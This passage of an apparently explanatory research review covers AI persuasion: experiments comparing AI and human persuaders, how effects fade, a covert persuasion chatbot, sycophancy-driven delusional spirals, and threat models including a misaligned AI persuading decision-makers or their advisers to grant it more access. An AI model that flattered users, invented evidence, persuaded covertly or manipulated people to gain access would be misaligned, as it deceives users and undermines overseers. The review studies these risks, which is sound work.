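| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

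The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place, but it made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none was higher than the AI average.

AI had its largest lead over humans among people who initially opposed the policy. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some of these people would probably have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion, because answers vary from day to day and someone who starts at 48 out of 100 needs to move only a few points. The gap of 16.5 percentage points between AI and humans is therefore more informative than the 48% figure, because software randomly assigned people to one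 or the other.

In the experiment on giving, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

### Why AI won

The AI models wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

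Across 13 groups of conversations, some with AI and some with humans, the average effect closely followed the logarithm of the average number of claims, which could account for 89% of the variation between the groups (R² = 0.89). After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in effect between AI and human persuaders.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

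### What a logarithm implies

In a logarithmic relation, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount:

effect = a + b × log₂(number of claims)

Here a is the effect of a single claim and b is the gain from each doubling of the number of claims. Comparing the limited and unlimited AI gives a rough value for b. The increase from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with 4.2 more points, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

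At that rate, going from 12 claims to 24 adds 2.6 points, or 0.22 points per extra claim. Going from 24 to 48 also adds 2.6 points, but over twice as many extra claims, so each one adds only 0.11. Between 48 and 96 claims, each extra claim adds about 0.05.

The gains keep shrinking but never stop, at least until people reach the end of the 100-point scale. This resembles the satiation formula with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the weights halved with each claim instead, 12 claims would have more than 99.9% of the effect of 37, and limiting the AI would have made almost no difference. The slope of 2.6 points is only a rough estimate, because the limits changed the AI's speed and the length of its replies as well as the number of claims. Extending the curve to hundreds of claims would be a guess.

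### Why the curve does not prove satiation

The curve compares groups of people who heard different numbers of claims from different persuaders. The researchers measured each person's attitude only before and after a conversation, so they could not compare it after the twelfth claim and after the thirty-seventh. The average can therefore level off even if no individual's response does.

Suppose that each person would change her mind if she heard one particular kind of argument, and that any given claim has a 5% chance of being that kind. After 12 claims, 46% of people have changed their minds, rising to 85% after 37 claims and 98% after 74. The last 37 claims persuade only another 13% of people, so influence levels off across the group. No individual shows satiation, though, because each person keeps her view until she hears the right claim and then changes her mind at once.

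Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility and two others. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last would help explain why false claims worked about as well as true ones, though people may simply have been unable to tell them apart.

The persuader could also cause the curve. Someone with room for only a dozen claims will probably try to use the best ones, so a longer list may contain weaker claims. In that case, later claims would add less even if the listener gave every claim its full weight.

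Satiation also concerns repeated messages on the same point, whereas the 37 claims in a conversation may cover many points. These explanations imply different results for a second conversation. If people respond only to the argument that suits them, a chatbot with new arguments the following week could still persuade some of the people it didn't persuade the first time. But if it has already used its best arguments, it will have little effect, even on people who are still willing to listen.

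### Shorter replies and single messages

A stronger test is to randomly vary the amount of argument while keeping the persuader the same. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts* with people who believed a conspiracy theory. In their first experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot told to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, which roughly halved the length of its replies. In the second, 336 people had a full conversation, 364 read a single message tailored to their belief, and 203 chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

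Neither the shorter replies nor the single message detectably weakened the effect, but telling the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments weakened it substantially. So people seem to have needed evidence, but perhaps not much of it.

This does not contradict the logarithmic curve. Costello and colleagues designed the first experiment to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the effect, but not a smaller drop. If halving the replies also halved the number of claims, the rough slope from the policy conversations predicts a loss of only 2.6 points. That is about a fifth of the effect in the earlier experiments, where arguments against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by about 12 points among people who were unsure about it.

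In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on British politics, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a static message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so each extra turn added, on average, much less than the static message did. But a static message can contain as many arguments as several turns of chat, so this comparison is only weak evidence that people become less responsive as a conversation goes on.

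The two sets of results could differ because they cover different topics. One good piece of counterevidence can be enough to undermine a specific conspiracy theory, whereas someone's view of housing policy may depend on costs, fairness and the effect on their own street. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying argument length on both kinds of topic.

### Belief change within one conversation

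Researchers have to ask for a person's belief more than once to see whether later messages affect it less than earlier ones. Moore and colleagues collected ratings during conversations with GPT-5, most of which lasted four turns. The people whose beliefs moved far did so early, then drifted partway back and settled.

Satiation predicts the early jump, but regression to the mean probably explains part of it. An unusually low first rating would tend to rise after the first message whatever the chatbot wrote, and then stay about level. That rise would look like persuasion because the chatbot always argued against the participant's first answer, or for the claim if that answer was exactly in the middle.

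That can't explain a total change of 44 points, and participants who talked about an unrelated subject changed their ratings less. But it could make the first message seem more influential than it was and the later ones less influential.

Part of the drift back could also be regression to the mean. A group chosen because its members' ratings moved a lot will include some people whose highest ratings were unusually high by chance, and their next ratings will tend to be lower. Alternatively, people may have had second thoughts. Forgetting is less likely, since the conversations lasted ten minutes at most.

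If the drift is real, longer conversations are not always more persuasive, and the result of a before-and-after study depends on when the conversation ends. Ending the conversation right after the jump would give a larger effect than ending it two messages later, but the larger figure would be a worse guide to what people believe the next day.

### How fast the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026 and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Over the same period, the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

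Because 1.9 points remained months later, people were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. They would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long. AI's changes also do not seem to be shallower than those humans achieve. AI kept 14% of its effect and humans kept 5%, although fast, dense messages might be expected to fade sooner because they leave people no time to think.

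Follow-ups after shorter gaps found more of the effect remaining, such as roughly 40% after one month in the 2025 experiments. The effect faded least in the 2024 conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, where conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about a fifth and the reduction was just as large two months later.

The results on political attitudes don't fit a constant rate of decay. The 2025 follow-up found about 40% of the effect left after one month, and the other follow-up found 14% left after ten months. If 40% survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. People may lose much of the change in the first few weeks and keep the rest for a long time. But the two follow-ups involved different models and different participants, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how the effect fades.

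Forecasters who have only a one-month follow-up should therefore be careful about extrapolating from it. Assuming that the effect keeps fading at a constant rate would suggest that none of it remains by the end of the year, while assuming that whatever remains after one month is permanent would overstate how much lasts.

Decay also depends on what people hear afterwards. Someone who has changed her mind about taxes soon meets the opposing arguments again in the news, whereas someone who has given up an obscure conspiracy theory may never hear it defended again. That would explain why the conspiracy effects lasted, though beliefs about facts may also be more stable than attitudes to policy. The effects of political advertising, which competes with many other messages, fade quickly. In the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, political scientists randomised when and where television advertisements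 ran and found large effects on voters' preferences that soon disappeared.

Small effects that last could still build up. If each conversation left a permanent effect of 1.9 points, and these effects added up, seven conversations would leave about 13 points. If people responded less to each further conversation, the total would be much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, which their own follow-up could not show.

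### Eight weeks of covert argument

The eight-week field experiment described by Kalla comes closest to testing repeated political persuasion in ordinary use. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about one point and nine points.

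The covert chatbot waited for the policy to come up, so its users may have heard few arguments. Alternatively, they may have heard many, with the later ones adding little. Counting how often the policy came up would help separate these explanations, but we can also narrow them down with some arithmetic.

Low exposure could explain the whole result. If one user in ten had a full argument with the chatbot about the policy, and it had the same effect as the open conversation, while the other nine heard nothing about it, the average shift would be 0.036 standard deviations.

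Satiation alone could not explain why eight weeks of covert argument had a much smaller total effect than one open conversation. Under satiation, the first message has its full effect and later ones add to it, so eight weeks of argument should do at least as much as the first argument alone. If everyone had heard even one covert argument as strong as the open conversation, satiation would leave the average at 0.36 or above. Satiation could still explain why many weak arguments failed to add up to a large effect.

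Decay doesn't fully explain the gap either. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than that of an argument in the first week. But if everyone had heard one full-strength argument at the start and kept 40% of its effect each month, the shift would still have been about 0.06 standard deviations after two months, nearly twice what the experiment found. Any later argument would have increased the shift.

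Most users therefore probably heard few arguments, heard weak ones or paid them little attention. The arguments could plausibly have been weak, because a chatbot that has to hide its aim while helping with something else can't spend 14 minutes arguing for a tax change. The secrecy itself is unlikely to have made the chatbot less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably alter the effect. In the disclosure experiment on policy attitudes, revealing the chatbot's instructions made it less persuasive.

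Which explanation is right matters most for chatbots that behave differently from this one. If exposure was low, a chatbot that kept steering the conversation towards the policy might have a much larger effect, unless people grew tired of it. Steering would achieve little if people had already heard all they were willing to take in. Counting how often the policy came up would not fully settle which explanation is right, because people who often talk about economic policy may also hold firmer views on it. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This argument is especially relevant to elections.

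### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

People may also grow tired of the chatbot itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how people's feelings about an AI change with use. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

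The researchers varied how much the AI behaved like someone seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or sharing supposed experiences. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The five settings ranged from cold and formal to very warm.

People liked moderately warm models best and became most attached to them, while the warmest models were less appealing. The "dose" here is the strength of a trait, not the number of conversations, so this result doesn't show that people tire of an AI with repeated exposure. An experiment that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would miss the peak between them.

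In the trial, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from ratings of the warm models, which fell by 0.17 points per session, and the rest came from ratings of the cold ones, which rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed.

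Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week the participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and these ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, slightly faster with the warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect the coming loss of daily access when the trial ended. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the AI.

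People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less over time but became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a separation between liking and wanting. Falling ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that users will stop listening to a source. A person can find a chatbot less engaging each week and still keep coming back and hearing its arguments.

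These measures concern liking and attachment, so they can't show whether the chatbot's arguments would have become more or less persuasive. The month did change some of the participants' beliefs, including whether AI is conscious, and people came to see the relationship-seeking models as more like a friend than a tool. If people trust a friend's judgement more than a tool's output, a chatbot's arguments could become more persuasive even as people enjoy its company less.

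## Can a chatbot that only agrees mislead a rational user?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on users' ratings, and users often rate agreement highly. Journalists and politicians have blamed sycophancy for "delusional spirals", in which people become certain of outlandish ideas over long conversations. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

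Chandra and colleagues asked whether someone who reasons well and doesn't want flattery could still end up in the same position as these people.

### One round of conversation

The simulated user talks to a chatbot about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. The claim is true in the simulation, but she starts out assigning it a probability of 0.5.

Each round begins with the user stating an opinion, chosen at random according to her beliefs. If she gives a probability of 0.3 that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 30% chance of saying so. The bot then looks up two facts, such as two headlines. As in the earlier vaccine example, each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are not. When the bot replies impartially, it reports one of the two at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whichever best supports the opinion she just stated,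 or invents a headline if neither does. She updates by Bayes' rule as if every reply were impartial, so she treats each headline as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for or against vaccine safety.

This bot supports whichever opinion she states, including that vaccines are safe, and does not favor either view. But each confirmation makes her more likely to state the same opinion next time and have it confirmed again. She passes 99% certainty in the false claim once she has received 12 more items for it than against it, because 1.5^12 is about 130 and 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1.

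Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate (the share of replies that are sycophantic) and counted the users who ever became more than 99% certain of the false claim. This was very rare with an impartial bot and clearly more common at a sycophancy rate of 10%. At 100%, it happened in half of the conversations, because the bot's replies then don't depend on the facts and the user is equally likely to become certain of the truth or of the falsehood.

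With no limit on the number of rounds, the same settings imply false certainty in about 0.8% of conversations at a sycophancy rate of zero, 3% at 10%, 31% at 50% and 50% at 100%. At 10%, the false certainty would not usually last, because even a user who always says that vaccines are dangerous would get reassuring facts in 54% of rounds and would tend to drift back toward the truth. The loop sustains a false belief only if more than about one reply in six is sycophantic.

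Invented facts alone also mislead people, so the researchers compared the sycophantic bot with one that invents facts at random, whatever the user says. When every reply is invented, the random bot produces false certainty in about 23% of conversations. The sycophantic bot's rate is more than twice as high because of the feedback loop.

The rate for real chatbots is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite tests by Fanous and colleagues that suggest 50% to 70%. But those tests measured how often models changed their answers when users disagreed, not how often they found or invented evidence for whatever the user said. Only about 15% of cases involved a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

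### Two remedies that only partly work

The researchers then tried limiting the bot to true facts and telling the user that the bot might be sycophantic. The table shows in which cases false certainty was clearly more common than with an impartial bot.

| | Bot can invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| User trusts the bot | At every rate from 10%, reaching half of conversations at 100% | At every rate from 10%, but less often |
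| User knows it may be sycophantic | At rates from 10% to 50% | At every rate from 20% |

A truthful bot can still choose which facts to report. If vaccines are safe, an impartial bot gives a worried user an alarming headline 40% of the time. A sycophantic bot chooses between two headlines, so it can give that user an alarming one whenever at least one is alarming, which is 64% of the time. The headlines still favor the truth somewhat, because a user who says vaccines are safe gets a reassuring one 84% of the time.

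That advantage depends on the bot having only two facts to choose from, a number the researchers picked for convenience. With ten facts, it could find a true but alarming headline more than 99% of the time. A real chatbot can search the whole web, so limiting it to true statements may help much less than the simulation suggests.

The informed user has to work out both whether vaccines are safe and how sycophantic the bot is. Suppose she knows that half of its replies are sycophantic and that it can invent facts. If she says vaccines are dangerous and it agrees, the likelihood ratio is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, because it would probably have agreed anyway. If it disagrees, she can give the reply its full weight, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of safety, because a sycophantic reply would never contradict her.

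The simulated user doesn't know how often the bot flatters her and has to infer it from the replies. A run of agreement could mean that the bot is flattering her or that the evidence supports her view, and she sometimes draws the wrong conclusion. Very high rates of flattery are easier to spot, which is why false certainty became less common from 60% upwards when the bot could invent facts. Selected true facts look more like ordinary evidence, so the truthful bot misled informed users more often than the bot that could invent facts.

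However, the remaining risk is small. A Bayesian with an accurate model of her source can't often be both sure and wrong. This user initially considers every sycophancy rate equally likely. Averaged over those rates, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The large effects in the simulation all come from users who wrongly believe the bot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues point out that small effects could still matter, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

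### The same bot and other update rules

Some departures from Bayes' rule protect people from a sycophantic chatbot, so we can't assume that real people would resist one less well than an ideal Bayesian would. Chandra and colleagues nevertheless treat the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist, and The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* concludes from this that real people should be expected to do worse.

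Each user in the table starts at 0.5 and hears repeated confirmations of the false claim. The last column shows the average effect of impartial evidence from other sources once the user believes the claim.

| How the user updates | Confirmations needed to pass 99% | Effect of impartial outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, trusting the bot | 12 | Pulls her back |
| Gives all evidence half its proper weight | 23 | Pulls her back more slowly |
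| Gives her prior slightly too little weight (α = 0.9) | Never passes 98.3% | Pulls her back |
| Satiation (each confirmation has half the weight of the last) | Never passes 69% | Pulls her back if it makes new points |
| Biased assimilation (opposing evidence gets a quarter of its weight) | 12 | Pushes her further |
| Backfire (opposing evidence gets a weight of minus a quarter) | 12 | Pushes her further |

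A satiated user is much safer than the ideal Bayesian, though she would also be slow to learn the truth from an honest bot. Underweighting the prior even slightly keeps a user below the threshold. But these limits hold only if each confirmation is weak. A chatbot that offered stronger evidence could take the third user past 99%, and one that kept making new points might never satiate the fourth.

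Biased assimilation and backfire make no difference while the bot only confirms what the user believes, because the user sees no contrary evidence to discount or resist. Researchers therefore could not distinguish these rules from Bayes' rule in an experiment that exposed people only to agreement.

### What outside evidence would change

The simulated user has no other source of information. A real one might read a newspaper or talk to a doctor.

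Each impartial item favours the truth with probability 0.6 and the falsehood with probability 0.4, so on average it moves a Bayesian only a fifth as far as one confirmation does. She would need five items to offset a single invented confirmation. If half of the bot's replies were sycophantic, two outside items per round would be enough. Two per round would also more than offset a bot that was always sycophantic but had to choose between two true facts. A single stronger item, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would undo more than five confirmations.

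With biased assimilation, mixed evidence makes people's views more extreme, so the user here would become more convinced of the falsehood even though 60% of the items oppose it. Telling her to check other sources would help only if much more than 60% of the items in them opposed the falsehood.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe recovery differently. In their model, a strong enough feedback loop creates two stable beliefs, one true and one false. Weak outside evidence shifts a deluded user only slightly, but strong, genuine evidence can move her to the true belief. The strength of the loop is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by her love of flattery, so a user who doesn't care for flattery is never trapped. The model assumes that users have this weakness for flattery, which Chandra and colleagues left out, and its equations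 have not been fitted to real users.

### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves its claim, mentioned earlier, about a bot that draws examples from what the user's beliefs predict. Suppose a user gives a theory a probability of 0.60 and each example has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The next example has a 0.52 probability of supporting the theory, which would raise her probability to 0.69; otherwise it falls to 0.50. Her expected probability is still 0.60. Over many rounds, users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each becomes more certain of one theory or another.

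The researchers tested this idea on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule that produced them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many other rules also fit, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants gave a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence between rounds, and its instructions varied.

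| What the AI was told to do | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show even numbers from a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the task, with no instructions about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the AI praised participants and validated their thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

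People using the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those using the one told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot's users found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, which is good evidence that a chatbot can make people less likely to find a rule simply by choosing unhelpful examples. Discovery rates differed little enough between people whose guesses were confirmed and people whose guesses were contradicted that the difference could be due to chance, but the difference in their confidence was too large for that.

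Confirmation raised confidence only slightly, while the other sequences lowered it a lot. In this task, agreement mainly kept people from having doubts they should have had. Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers. That comparison is slightly uncertain because 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed.

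The AI chose the sequences, so participants' habit of looking for confirming examples can't explain the differences between the groups. But the experiment didn't test whether participants updated by Bayes' rule. Few people care about a number puzzle, so someone might give up the guess "increases by two" far more easily than a belief that she has made a great discovery.

### Ordinary chatbots in short conversations

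A larger experiment found that a sycophantic chatbot can do the opposite of what the feedback loop predicts. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans a series of decisions drawn from 30 types, including investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for about three minutes or went straight to their decision.

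The chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to agree with participants and flatter them, and about 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

If participants had treated every consideration as equally strong new evidence, as the simulated user does, they should have moved further towards their initial leaning. The 38% of considerations that went against that leaning may have had more effect because they were less familiar. Participants may also have discounted the chatbot's agreement. With a second version of the chatbot, told to be more sycophantic, 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the moderating effect almost disappeared.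 So sycophancy pushed people towards their initial views, but not enough to outweigh the effect of the useful information.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a smaller difference between chatbots. They had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy first, and two sycophantic versions. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default. That fits the number puzzle, where agreement mostly kept people from becoming less confident, though the evidence is weaker because the researchers tested several outcomes. The default was also far from neutral, agreeing with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests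 where 50% would show no bias.

These conversations lasted minutes, and most participants had no reason to become obsessed with the topic. The conversations are good evidence about everyday advice but provide little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for weeks.

### Logs from real delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples, defined 28 kinds of behaviour and used a language model to label every message. The model's labels agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

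More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. This figure is less striking than it looks because the researchers counted summarising what a user had said as sycophancy, and chatbots also do that in ordinary conversations. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

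The users in these logs received a great deal of validation, but we can't tell whether it caused their delusions, because the study included only logs with signs of delusion and had no comparison group. Chatbots may have been just as agreeable to thousands of people who came to no harm.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of influence in the order of messages in logs from 19 users recruited in the same way. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Delusional messages from users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while those from chatbots had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users.

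This is better evidence of a loop than a count of flattering messages, but it isn't proof. A user might be growing more convinced because of something outside the chat, such as weeks without sleep. The chatbot's replies might reflect the change before her own messages state it plainly, and would then predict what she writes next without having caused it. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. An experiment could settle the question, but inducing delusions would be unethical.

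The strongest influence Mehta and colleagues found was the effect of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves this out, since its bot responds only to the user's latest statement. If the user voices a doubt, the bot supports it, which gives her a chance to abandon a false belief. A chatbot that stays consistent with its earlier claims could remove that chance, so making chatbots less agreeable might not be enough to keep them from misleading users.

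*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that explanations based on sycophancy focus too much on beliefs. The logs give this some support. All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have become affectionate.

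### Does the user have to be biased?

An agreeable chatbot can mislead even an unbiased user if she treats its replies as impartial evidence and hears little from anyone else.

But this can't be the usual situation. The simulation implies that at a sycophancy rate of 50%, nearly a third of trusting users would become certain of a falsehood if they talked for long enough. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The few hundred documented cases are surely an undercount, but false certainty on that scale would be hard to miss. Most people probably have shorter conversations, know more about the subject, get information elsewhere or discount what the chatbot tells them.

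A trusting Bayesian would usually recover with enough good evidence, so bias could help explain why a few people stay convinced when family and doctors contradict them. Torres's delusion kept growing even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. But he had also cut ties with his family on its advice, and losing other sources of evidence could keep an unbiased person deluded too. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the chat logs, which don't record what else the users heard or how much weight they gave it.

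## Which threat models depend on which rule?

AI could influence people in several ways, and no single update rule makes all of them dangerous. The table lists six threat models, the rule each one needs, and what would happen to it under the other rules. It does not cover whether people would listen to the AI.

| Threat model | Rule it needs | What happens under the other rules | Does the evidence support the rule it needs? |
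|---|---|---|---|
| Mass political persuasion by open conversation | Bayesian updating, or any rule that moves opponents towards the message | Biased assimilation: opponents barely move. Backfire: opponents move away. Satiation: the first conversation works but repeats add little | Yes, for one conversation |
| Slow covert drift from a widely used assistant | Bayesian updating, with every nudge taken as fresh evidence | Biased assimilation: mostly people who already lean that way drift. Backfire: opponents drift the other way. Satiation: the drift soon stops | Little so far |
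| Spirals with an agreeable chatbot | Bayesian updating, with too much trust in the chatbot | Biased assimilation and backfire: the same spiral, but harder to reverse. Satiation: it stops unless the chatbot makes new points | Partly: people do trust chatbots too much, but short conversations rarely produce anything like a spiral |
| Polarisation by recommenders | Biased assimilation or backfire | Bayes: people who see the same items tend to converge, but different feeds can separate them. Satiation: each item adds less | Weakly. There is better evidence that people choose sources that suit them |
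| Promotion of false beliefs at scale | Bayesian updating, with invented evidence taken as real | Biased assimilation: it works mainly on people inclined to believe. Backfire: doubters reject the claim more firmly, but believers resist correction. Satiation: repeating one claim soon adds little | Yes, in experiments |
| Targeted influence on a few decision-makers | Bayesian updating is enough | Biased assimilation, backfire and satiation each call for different tactics | Hardly any direct evidence |

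### Open argument and slow drift

A campaign that tries to win over the public through open conversation needs its opponents to move towards its position. The evidence suggests they do. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran an experiment with 6,157 people in which four models argued against each participant's stated view on the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants living in the US illegally. Compared with a placebo group, the share of people who took the chatbot's side rose by 12 percentage points with Grok 4 and 19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Supporters and opponents of each policy both moved towards the arguments. However, this measure would miss a minority whose views hardened, because it counts someone who went from disagreeing to strongly disagreeing the same as someone who didn't move.

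People may even resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against people's views on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who thought they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. But in Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment on immigration, a chatbot that claimed to be human was exactly as persuasive as one that said it was an AI. AI's advantage may therefore be limited to subjects people don't much care about.

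Slow drift depends far more on what happens after the first message. Suppose an assistant nudges its users towards a policy once a week, and each nudge is worth a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. If the nudges add up and nothing fades, users move about 13 points in a year. If each nudge has half the effect of the last, users never move more than half a point in total. If every nudge keeps its full effect but 60% of the accumulated change fades each month, the total levels off at about 1.3 points. The one-point shift in the eight-week trial of a covert chatbot is closer to the low figures, but that may be because users heard few arguments. Biased assimilation would make the drift small and uneven, since people who already favoured the policy would move and its opponents mostly would not.

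### Agreeable chatbots and recommenders

Chandra and colleagues showed that a user must trust an agreeable chatbot's replies too much to spiral with it, but she can otherwise be a perfect Bayesian. The other rules mainly affect how far her beliefs move and whether contrary evidence can bring them back. Misplaced trust is not enough to cause a spiral, since Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot made people's choices more moderate. But this threat concerns a few people over weeks or months, so short experiments are a poor guide to it.

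The theorems about recommenders depend on biased assimilation or on the backfire built into the geometric model, and experiments give only weak support for either. Polarisation can happen without them. Suppose two undecided Bayesians each read ten items, one seeing only items that favour a claim by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the other only items that count against it by the same ratio. If they take the items as a fair sample, they end up giving the claim probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. If they know that the feed shows people whatever suits them, the selection is no evidence about the claim, and they should move much less. Recommenders can therefore still polarise people, but the harm comes from what the feed selects and from users who don't allow for the selection. A more balanced feed would help these two readers, whereas under strong biased assimilation it could drive people further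 apart.

### False beliefs and powerful targets

To spread false beliefs, an actor needs people to treat invented evidence as real. Costello and colleagues found that they often do, since a chatbot could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as easily as lower it. The UK AI Security Institute adds that the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate, so an actor who wanted only to persuade could also end up spreading falsehoods. Corrections usually work, but this threat would be much worse if they backfired and made believers cling to the false claim. The actor's harder problem is finding an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Those operations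 used much weaker models than today's, but a better model would not have given them readers.

An AI could influence a few decision-makers without exploiting any weakness in their reasoning. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in her interest and show her true evidence for it. An AI that was very good at finding actions that served both her interests and its own aims could influence even a perfect Bayesian. Binder treats this as a lower limit on how persuasive AI could become. This kind of persuasion limits harm to the target, because she gains from the action, but other people may not gain. For example, a manager could have excellent reasons to give a capable system more access to company computers, while everyone else could bear the risk.

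An AI could also work on the people around its target. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could reach the target's allies, constituents and social media feed. Suppose a minister gives a 0.20 probability that a merger would help consumers, and five advisers each bring her an argument that it would, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If she treats the arguments as independent, she ends at 0.89. If all five advisers got the same argument from the same assistant, she should count it once and end at 0.33. With the weights from the earlier examples and all five arguments counted, she would end at 0.49 under satiation, 0.37 under biased assimilation and 0.10 under backfire.

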